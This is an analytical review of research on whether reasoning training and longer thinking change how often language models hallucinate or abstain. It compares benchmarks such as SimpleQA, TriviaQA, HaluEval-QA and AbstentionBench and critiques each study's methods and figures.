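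Yao and colleagues also tried to test whether the models' internal states still indicated when an answer would be wrong. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state at the end of the question and predicts whether its answer will be right. They report that the probe's accuracy fell after reinforcement learning alone or distillation alone and rose after the two were combined. However, nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, so the table probably contains the wrong numbers. The probe for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero supposedly scored 15.5%, but always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 84%. The published figures are therefore no evidence about whether the models' internal states predict their errors.

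Their last check showed that the amount by which training changed a model's weights can't explain which models got worse at recalling facts. GLM-Z1-32B's weights differed from its baseline's by almost 300 times as much, on average, as DeepMath-Zero's did, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

### Li and Ng's three tests

Li and Ng, also at the National University of Singapore, compared six pairs of models. One pair was V3 and R1, and another was Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its reasoning model QwQ-32B. The other four each paired a Qwen or Llama chat model with a same-sized model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

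The comparison uses three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. The model writes an answer, and a specially trained version of GPT-3 judges whether it is truthful. HalluQA works the same way, but has 450 questions in Chinese and uses GPT-4 as the judge. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and the model has to pick the true one. The hallucination rate is the share of untruthful answers on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, and the share of wrong choices on HaluEval-QA.

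Li and Ng report that hallucination rose on all three tests after reasoning training. They give exact scores for both models in three of the six pairs. The table converts these scores to hallucination rates, in percent. The last row comes from the same results but was not one of the six pairs.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0 → 54.8 | 29.4 → 48.2 | 40.9 → 48.9 |
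| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 → 93.1 | 61.6 → 88.4 | 68.0 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.6 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 85.4 | 87.8 → 95.4 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 41.0 → 37.6 | 37.4 → 29.8 | 46.9 → 44.0 |

By contrast, OpenAI's o1 hallucinated less than GPT-4o on all three tests, although only the difference on HaluEval-QA is clearly too large to be chance. Li and Ng's data therefore don't support a general claim that reasoning models hallucinate more on these tests. OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA and PersonQA also show o1 hallucinating less than GPT-4o.

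On HaluEval-QA, guessing between two answers should give a hallucination rate of about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's was 88.4%. Li and Ng probably counted responses with no usable choice as hallucinations, since it's hard to believe that the false answers were tempting enough for a model to pick them nearly nine times out of ten. They told the models to put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, and a response that ignored this might have received no credit. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B guessed whenever it gave a usable answer, only about 23% of its responses were usable.

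Unusable responses would matter less for R1, but they could still explain part of its score. If R1 were as accurate as V3 whenever it made a usable choice, about 27% of its responses would have to be unusable to produce that score. That seems high for such a capable model, so formatting probably isn't the whole explanation.

### The 200 cases

Li and Ng randomly sampled 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and sorted R1's mistakes by hand. Most came from a false step in the reasoning. The next most common problem was sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, which Yao and colleagues call think-answer mismatch. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer but abandoned it after further reasoning. A last category included incomplete responses, which suggests that at least some unusable output counted as hallucination.

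The sample is useful for describing R1's mistakes, but it can't show whether R1 makes more of them than V3, because it includes only questions on which R1 did worse. If both models answered all 10,000 questions, their overall scores imply that V3 was right and R1 wrong on between 1,880 and 4,820 of them, and that R1 was right and V3 wrong on between 0 and 2,940. A sample of the questions that only R1 got right might have shown cases where its reasoning corrected mistakes that V3 made.

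The sample also doesn't show that reasoning caused the mistakes. When a reasoning model gives a wrong answer, its reasoning will usually contain a false step. V3 may give a wrong answer for the same underlying reason, such as incorrect information about a person or place, but leave less of a record of it.

Li and Ng blame hallucination on reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Their model pairs are weak evidence for this, because four of the six reasoning models learned by imitating R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Li and Ng also propose a training method that rewards each reasoning sentence the supplied evidence supports and penalizes each one it contradicts. With this method, a Qwen2.5-7B base model went from 48% to 83% correct on HaluEval-QA.

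### Why the studies disagree about R1

R1's improvement over V3 in recalling facts seems real. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports a rise from 24.9% to 30.1% on SimpleQA. Yao and colleagues used a different grader and measured a similar rise, from 23.8% to 28.5%.

But R1 could have given both more right answers and more wrong answers than V3, as o3 did compared with o1. In Yao and colleagues' results, R1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 4.7 percentage points higher than V3's. If V3's abstention rate was more than 4.7 points higher than R1's, then R1 also gave more wrong answers. The accuracy figures don't show whether it was.

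A difference in abstention might also help explain the TruthfulQA and HalluQA results. Li and Ng's rate on these benchmarks is the share of untruthful answers, and "I don't know" is not an untruthful answer. If R1 abstained less often than V3, it could have answered more questions correctly and still had a higher rate.

That can't explain the result on HaluEval-QA, where the gap between R1 and V3 was largest, because the test asks models to choose one of two answers and abstaining is not a valid response. HaluEval-QA also tests whether a model can tell a true answer from a false one, whereas TriviaQA tests whether it can produce the answer from memory. Long reasoning might help a model retrieve a fact but also give it more opportunities to accept a plausible falsehood. The two studies used different questions, so comparing them doesn't test this idea directly.

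The studies also used different temperature settings, which control how often a model picks less likely words. Li and Ng ran all the models they tested at 1.0, while Yao and colleagues used 0.6 for both V3 and R1, as DeepSeek does when it tests R1. A higher temperature could do more harm to a reasoning model, which writes much more text before it answers and so has more chances to go wrong. Li and Ng's high mathematics scores for R1 may not show that it worked properly in their setup, because their scores for V3 and R1 on two of the tests are identical to those in DeepSeek's paper and were probably copied from there.

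Language may account for some of the disagreement. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did better than V3 on SimpleQA but worse on a Chinese version of it, where accuracy fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. R1 also did worse on HalluQA, which is in Chinese. R1 scored 66.9% on the Chinese version of SimpleQA just before its final round of training, which added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Perhaps that round made R1 refuse more questions in Chinese, but these scores can't confirm it.

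The studies don't really contradict each other. R1 recalls more facts than V3 in English, but it did worse at resisting common falsehoods and at choosing between a true and a false answer. The last result is less certain because of the odd scores on HaluEval-QA. R1 also added more unsupported details to summaries in Vectara's tests, so better recall evidently didn't make it more reliable in general.

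### Are these the right models to compare?

Yao and colleagues used the starting model as the baseline for most of their pairs, but not for most of the models that improved. V3 and GLM-4-9B are chat models, and the Qwen3-32B comparison uses one model with thinking switched off and on. By contrast, seven of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning or distillation alone had a base model as their baseline. (The exception is R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Yao and colleagues label Llama-3.3-70B a base model, but DeepSeek lists the instruct version as the starting model.)

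This would bias the comparison if base models tend to do better on factual tests than chat models, and there are signs that they do. Li and Ng tested both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the base model beat the chat model on all three of their tests, by 1.5 to 9.6 points. In Yao and colleagues' results, Qwen3-14B-Base got 7.8% of SimpleQA right, while the larger Qwen3-32B got 5.8% with thinking off and 6.7% with it on. If Yao and colleagues had compared Qwen3-32B with a base model of its own size, they might have found a decline on SimpleQA instead of an improvement.

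One likely reason is that chat training teaches models to decline some questions. A base model that has just seen three worked examples will probably answer the next question too, and some of its guesses will be right. If so, part of the drop from a base model to a reasoning model comes from ordinary chat behavior rather than from learning to reason, and the reasoning model might even give fewer false answers.

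Still, the two pairs that break the pattern both support Yao and colleagues' conclusion. GLM-Z1-32B had both kinds of training and beat a base model, clearly on TriviaQA and slightly on SimpleQA. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost five points on SimpleQA even though its baseline was a chat model. Two pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the choice of baseline doesn't fully explain the results.

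R1-Zero is a bigger problem for the finding about reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained it without a cold start, and it got 30.3% of SimpleQA right, about the same as R1 and five points more than V3. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 32 billion for the three models that Yao and colleagues tested, so this kind of training may harm small models more. The three smaller models may also have been trained less successfully. Either way, reinforcement learning without a cold start doesn't necessarily make a model worse at recalling facts.

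In DeepSeek's records, imitation looks more harmful to SimpleQA scores than reinforcement learning. R1's score after the cold start was far below R1-Zero's, and it later rose with each round of reinforcement learning and fell with the second round of imitation. This fits the poor results for distilled models. But the pattern doesn't hold on the Chinese version of the test, where the second round of imitation raised accuracy and the last round of reinforcement learning lowered it.

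Li and Ng's pairings are further from ideal. DeepSeek's paper identifies the starting model for five of their six reasoning models, but Li and Ng compared none of the five with its starting model. For instance, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialized in mathematics, but they compared it with the general chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did the same with the 1.5B model. The math model may already have been worse than the chat model at factual questions before DeepSeek taught it to reason, so the gap between R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the chat model probably overstates the effect of distillation.

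Qwen3-32B was both grader and test subject, but this is a smaller concern. It was given the reference answers, so grading didn't depend on its own recall of the facts. Any bias toward its own style of answer would probably have applied whether thinking was off or on. The scores it gave V3 and R1 were also close to DeepSeek's own figures, at 1.1 and 1.6 points lower respectively. These small gaps also suggest that the worked examples in the prompt, which DeepSeek advises against, did little harm to R1's score.

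### Later evidence

Later papers have often simplified this disagreement. Wang and colleagues' survey says both studies consistently found more hallucination in reasoning models, and *PhantomBench* cites Yao and colleagues for the same general claim, but four of the models improved. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), treats the effect of the full training process as unsettled, which is closer to what the two studies found.

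The most direct follow-up on R1 is the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which compared updated versions of V3 and R1 and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The differences between the two models were within the margin of error. The questions were newly written, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. However, the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, although a gap as large as the one on HaluEval-QA would have been harder to miss.

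The same report gives some independent evidence that reasoning models don't always answer in line with their reasoning. A language model reviewed responses to college course questions and found such inconsistencies in 1.2% of those from the updated R1 and 8.0% of those from Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. These are shares of all responses, whereas Yao and colleagues counted only wrong ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But both sets of figures suggest that the problem is rare in some reasoning models and fairly common in others.

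Other work shows that accuracy alone can miss both improvements and harms. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that when longer thinking stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from hallucinating on a SimpleQA question, the model abstained in 88.8% of cases instead of finding the right answer. Accuracy would capture almost none of that improvement. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions made open models slightly more accurate but also more likely to pick false statements from their own earlier reasoning in a multiple-choice test.

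## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Many newer models have a switch for thinking, which avoids the problem of finding a fair baseline. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference in the answers must come from the thinking or from randomness in how the model generates text.

The switch works differently from model to model. Qwen3's prompt template can include an empty block where the thinking would go, so the model goes straight to its answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a thinking budget of zero tokens. GPT-5 has a "minimal" setting that produces few or no thinking tokens.

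Turning thinking off doesn't undo a model's reasoning training. That could explain an apparent contradiction in the survey by Wang and colleagues, which cites evidence that step-by-step prompting reduces hallucinations but also that reasoning models hallucinate more. Thinking before answering could reduce hallucinations even if reasoning training causes some.

### From no thinking to a little

The widest set of these comparisons is in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, which Zhao, Hooi and Ng first published in September 2025 and later extended. They tested six models with thinking on and off, without search tools, on 800 SimpleQA questions and on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that often require several facts. Despite the paper's title, they found that some thinking was usually better than none. Each cell gives the percentage right,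 then the percentage wrong.

| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 / 24.5 | 41.4 / 14.9 | 14.6 / 10.4 | 64.9 / 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 / 82.4 | 22.1 / 40.6 | 22.0 / 61.9 | 47.1 / 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 / 29.1 | 22.4 / 48.1 | 16.9 / 25.1 | 32.8 / 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 / 37.5 | 25.9 / 46.3 | 50.4 / 42.0 | 52.8 / 37.1 |
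| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 / 77.1 | 3.3 / 30.0 | 8.3 / 64.3 | 17.0 / 37.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 / 48.6 | 3.4 / 33.1 | 8.6 / 37.0 | 18.3 / 34.1 |

Thinking reduced errors per question for four of the six models on each test, though the four were not the same. Errors per attempt fell for all six on FRAMES. On SimpleQA, they fell from 55% to 26% for GPT-5 and from 85% to 65% for GPT-5 mini, but changed by about five percentage points or less for the other four.

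For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect of thinking depends on the measure. With thinking on, the share of SimpleQA questions it answered wrongly rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of its attempted answers that were wrong stayed close to 70%. It gave more wrong answers because it attempted more questions, abstaining on 30% with thinking and 58% without.

Qwen3-8B, by contrast, gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA with thinking on, because its abstentions rose from 19% to 67%. It gave no more right answers. If it had picked the extra abstentions at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 1.6%. Its accuracy was 3.3%, so thinking seems to have helped the model judge which questions to skip, though not find more answers.

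These comparisons are imperfect. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure, but left that instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude because it made them refuse more than 80% of questions. Claude's prompt also differed between modes, since only the thinking version told it to use up its thinking budget. For the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, "on" meant the lowest thinking setting, and Gemini's budget of 256 tokens was sometimes too small for it to finish.

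### From a little thinking to a lot

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept thinking on in 14 models and varied its length. They added a third test, 600 questions from Google's FACTS Parametric set, which resemble search engine queries. For OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini they changed the reasoning effort setting, and for Gemini and Claude they changed the token budget. The smaller open models have no such control, so whenever one tried to stop thinking, the researchers appended "Wait" to make it continue, up to 12 times.

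Accuracy barely changed for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort but got about the same share of questions right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, mainly because they had enough tokens to finish, but didn't improve beyond that.

Models often gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA at high reasoning effort than at low effort. The increase was 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Wrong answers fell for two models, by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

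Together, the two experiments suggest that the apparent effect of thinking on hallucinations depends on which effort levels are compared. GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 24.5% to 14.9% when it began to think, and a 9-point rise would take them back to about 24% at high effort. But at high effort it also got about twice as many questions right as it did with minimal thinking. Comparing only low and high effort would therefore suggest that thinking causes hallucinations, while comparing minimal and high effort would show a large gain in accuracy with no increase in wrong answers.

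### Willingness to answer

To find out where the extra errors came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's low-effort and high-effort responses to the same questions. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong only at high effort, it had abstained on 95.0% at low effort and answered the other 5% correctly. Grok-3 mini improved at high effort, and 93.1% of the wrong answers it no longer gave became abstentions.

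Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so if accuracy stays flat, any rise in wrong answers must come with an equal fall in abstentions. The question-by-question comparison also shows that few answers switched between right and wrong. It suggests that gpt-oss-20b was right to abstain on the questions it skipped at low effort, since it got nearly all of them wrong once it tried to answer them.

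Zhao and colleagues read some of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and describe a kind of confirmation bias that might explain why a longer chain of thought makes a model readier to answer. In one case the model wrote that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and then wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers first appear 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but only 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long. The wrong answers probably appeared after more text at high effort than at low effort.

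When asked for the amount of a bail bond from 2006, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained simply because it reached its 256-token budget while still planning how to look for the answer. With 512 tokens, it finished and gave a wrong figure.

The instructions affected the error rate at least as much as thinking did. When the prompt no longer included an invitation to say "I don't know", more than 70% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini on SimpleQA were wrong, as were over 90% of Qwen3-8B's. Longer thinking didn't consistently reduce errors under that prompt either.

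Spending the extra computation on separate attempts worked better. In another experiment, five models answered each question up to 15 times, and their most common response counted as final. The rate of wrong answers fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Again, most of the improvement came from the models abstaining.

### Recalling facts the model has stored

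Several studies from early 2026 report more favorable results for thinking, partly because they test whether a model can produce a fact at all. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but can't retrieve.

A fact counted as stored if the model, given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, correctly supplied what came next more than half the time. The test for recall was harder. Without the passage, the model had to answer four questions about the fact, each correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions were in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two were in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

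GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. Across the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of facts it hadn't stored. Thinking helped most with the facts that models were least able to recall directly. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11 on facts from popular ones.

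These models almost always attempted an answer, so the extra right answers mostly replaced wrong ones. But Calderon and colleagues class a fact as directly recalled if the model gets it right without thinking, even if it gets it wrong with thinking. Their recovery rate therefore counts the facts the model gains by thinking without subtracting any it loses.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (July 2026), from a University of Maryland team, counts both the answers that thinking corrected and those it spoiled. On TriviaQA, thinking corrected 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers and spoiled 7.5%. For example, the model correctly named Australia as the country that administers Christmas Island, but answered the United Kingdom when it had to think first. Some answers would change between any two runs, so thinking may not have caused all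 of these reversals. Thinking corrected more answers than it spoiled in all five sizes of Qwen3 that the team tested. The net gain was 6.9 points for the smallest model and 4.0 for the largest, Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B result agrees with Yao and colleagues' findings for that model's two modes.

In February, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reported larger gains from thinking. It compared three open reasoning models in their default mode with the same models forced to skip thinking. With thinking, gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, and Olmo-3-7B-Think's rose from 41.4% to 55.1%. A small model distilled from R1 gained only about a point. These figures could overstate what thinking adds, because forcing a model to skip a step it normally takes may put it at a disadvantage.

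### What the extra text does

*Thinking to Recall* (March 2026) includes a control for that problem. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model then answered in its usual thinking mode, but without any useful reasoning in its context.

On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy was 20.6% with thinking off, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real thinking. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple template questions, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. So on a single attempt, meaningless text gave at least three quarters of the accuracy gain from real thinking. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra computation and wasn't simply better in thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, and beyond that results got worse.

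The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Real thinking then clearly outperformed filler. The researchers also extracted the related facts the model had listed in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain. But pass@k ignores wrong answers (one right answer and 99 wrong ones count as a success), so it measures what a model could retrieve and is weak evidence of how often it hallucinates.

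Recalling related facts can also lower accuracy, because the model may invent them. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each chain of thought against the web. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy with false facts against its accuracy without them and got a slope of 0.84, where 1 would mean no difference. However, some questions had as few as ten attempts in a group, and random error in the accuracy without false facts lowers the slope even if false facts do no harm. False facts plausibly reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

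### One fact or two

One question in these studies is what year Mary Engle Pennington, a chemist who worked on food refrigeration, entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The answer is 2018. Nothing about her career determines that year, so a model can know it only from training. Thinking can give the model more computation to retrieve the date, but it can't help the model deduce it.

In this example from Gekhman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without thinking and 2018 with it, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the short one.

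The second question, from FRAMES, asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. With thinking off, a model has to find the year and match it to an album before it writes anything. With thinking on, it can write down that Picasso died in 1973, then list the band's albums by date: *Meddle* in 1971, *Obscured by Clouds* in 1972, *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 1973. It can read the year it wrote down while it looks for the album, and it can go back and check either step. But a mistake about the year would lead it confidently to the wrong album.

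Zhao and colleagues put the limit on thinking formally. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final response. Then

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c)\le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The response can't contain more information about the answer than the model does. If a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday, no amount of thinking will beat a one-in-365 guess. The result doesn't show how close a model already is to its limit, and Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that direct answers often fall well short of it.

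Search removes the limit by bringing in new information. On 200 difficult questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, when GPT-5 mini could search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

So thinking should help more with questions that combine several facts, and in the table above it did. Averaged over the six models, switching it on added about 19 points of accuracy on FRAMES and 7 on SimpleQA. Other tests don't show this pattern. In the Maryland study, Qwen3-8B gained less on HotpotQA, where each question requires two or more facts, than on TriviaQA (2.7 points versus 4.2). Gekhman and colleagues found no sign of a larger benefit on the more complex questions in SimpleQA Verified, but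 these were a small part of the set, so the estimate was imprecise.

Missing knowledge may be one reason. If a model can recall any given fact 90% of the time, it can recall both facts in a pair about 81% of the time, if the two are independent. If it can recall each fact only 50% of the time, this falls to 25%. Thinking makes it easier to combine facts, but a small model will often lack one of them.

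### Medical questions

Medical questions often require both recall and inference, since a model may have to know about a disease and also interpret symptoms or test results. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without step-by-step prompting. The first version appeared in March 2025, and a later revision covers 11 models on seven tasks. Step-by-step prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%, which cut its errors by at least three quarters.

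That large improvement came from a prompt, not from switching thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and may have been thinking before it answered in both conditions, in which case the gain measures the effect of extra instructions. The 86.4% figure is how often the improvement was statistically significant, not how big it was. In the first version, Kim and colleagues described the gains for newer models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as moderate but consistent.

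A later study, *Med-HEAL* (June 2026), got less favorable results on clinical questions about hospital discharge summaries. Step-by-step prompting helped some models and slightly reduced the accuracy of others. These questions depend less on recall because the summary supplies the patient's details. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 also had little room to improve, since they already scored over 89% without the prompt.

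## Questions that have no answer

No amount of thinking can supply information that a question leaves out, so a model has to either point out the gap or make up an answer.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) gives an example based on a competition problem. Someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number did they erase? This average is possible only if the limit is 69, so the erased number is 7.

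The altered version doesn't mention that the numbers start at 1. Now four sets of numbers fit, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. A model trained on ordinary mathematics problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The 17 in the fraction makes 18 a natural guess, but the model presented it as given. A model that had also trained on unanswerable problems replied that it didn't know. (Its reasoning wasn't perfect either, since it claimed that infinitely many combinations would fit.)

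### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions lack necessary context or have an unclear intent. Others contain a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or ask about things that may have changed since the model's training. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

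The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Besides admitting ignorance, adding caveats or answering only part of the question also counts as abstaining. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses. It was right on 88% of a human-labeled sample, but the responses in that sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models.

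Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including two matched pairs. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less. They also abstained less on the mathematics and science questions, even though reasoning training concentrates on those subjects. Training did improve s1.1's accuracy on the answerable questions, where it got more right than Qwen did.

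This comparison is better than most on factual recall because both baselines are the actual starting models and already had chat training.

However, both reasoning models learned by distillation alone. To study reinforcement learning, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during chat training, then got worse after reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage of chat training, so reasoning training isn't the only thing that can cause this problem.

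Raising s1.1's thinking budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B followed the same trend, while o1's results were mixed. Part of the fall may be an artifact of cutting the reasoning short. A model stopped after 512 tokens may abstain because it hasn't finished, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on a SimpleQA question, and not because it has detected that the problem lacks information.

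A system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, without making them wrongly decline many more answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness. It is still an easy improvement for developers to make, and it shows that part of the problem is how models interpret their instructions.

The results for OpenAI's models were less clear. o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not in general. Size made almost no difference among Llama models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

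### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested reinforcement learning more directly by training four small models themselves. They used about 40,000 competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Every problem has an answer, and the models earned a reward only for answering correctly.

They also had o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question itself. Two of the researchers checked 300 rewrites by hand and found that about 87% were unanswerable. They used 246 human-verified problems for testing.

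Standard reinforcement learning lowered all four models' refusal rates on all three sets of unanswerable questions and eliminated most of their refusals. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of word problems before training and 8% after. Song and colleagues report that refusals could fall by more than 80%, but this is relative to low starting rates, which averaged between 0% and about 20% depending on the model.

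The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares standard training with this mixture. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of unanswerable questions the models refused, and the last gives their average percentage accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

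| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Rewritten competition problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 34 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49 → 47 |

The three larger models refused far more often than they originally had, and their accuracy fell by two to four points on average. The largest single drop was ten points, on a set of only 40 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed on the mathematics problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of its training data. But when they made up 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

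Song and colleagues take the results on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, as a sign that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. That's possible, but all the factual questions in this test were unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse any question that didn't involve a calculation would also score close to 100%. Testing the same models on answerable factual questions, such as those in SimpleQA, would show which explanation is right.

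The scoring was also much stricter than AbstentionBench's. Only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box counted as a refusal, so a model that explained what was missing but put something else in the box would have failed. The models had instructions to use those words, and the same rule applied before and after training, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable. The exact rates probably depend as much on the required format as on hallucination.

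### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model could fail these tests because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found many failures of the second kind. The models' reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't.

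However, expressions of doubt are an unreliable sign that a question has no answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, the judge also counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions. The model s1.1 learned to write "Wait" and question its own work, so it expresses doubts about answerable questions too.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruct versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3, Olmo and Phi families. The questions came from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, a set of school mathematics problems with one value removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told models to abstain if it was.

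Even with this warning, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruct models were better at abstaining. This difference came mainly from four of the six pairs, and Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute it to reasoning training. But their main statistic, the gap between answering and abstaining, would also widen if reasoning training improved answers and didn't change abstention. It's therefore weaker evidence that abstention declined than the drop in recall on AbstentionBench.

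They also found that the models first mentioned missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. The warning in the prompt probably encouraged such early mentions, but some models still estimated the missing value, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated an answer from it.

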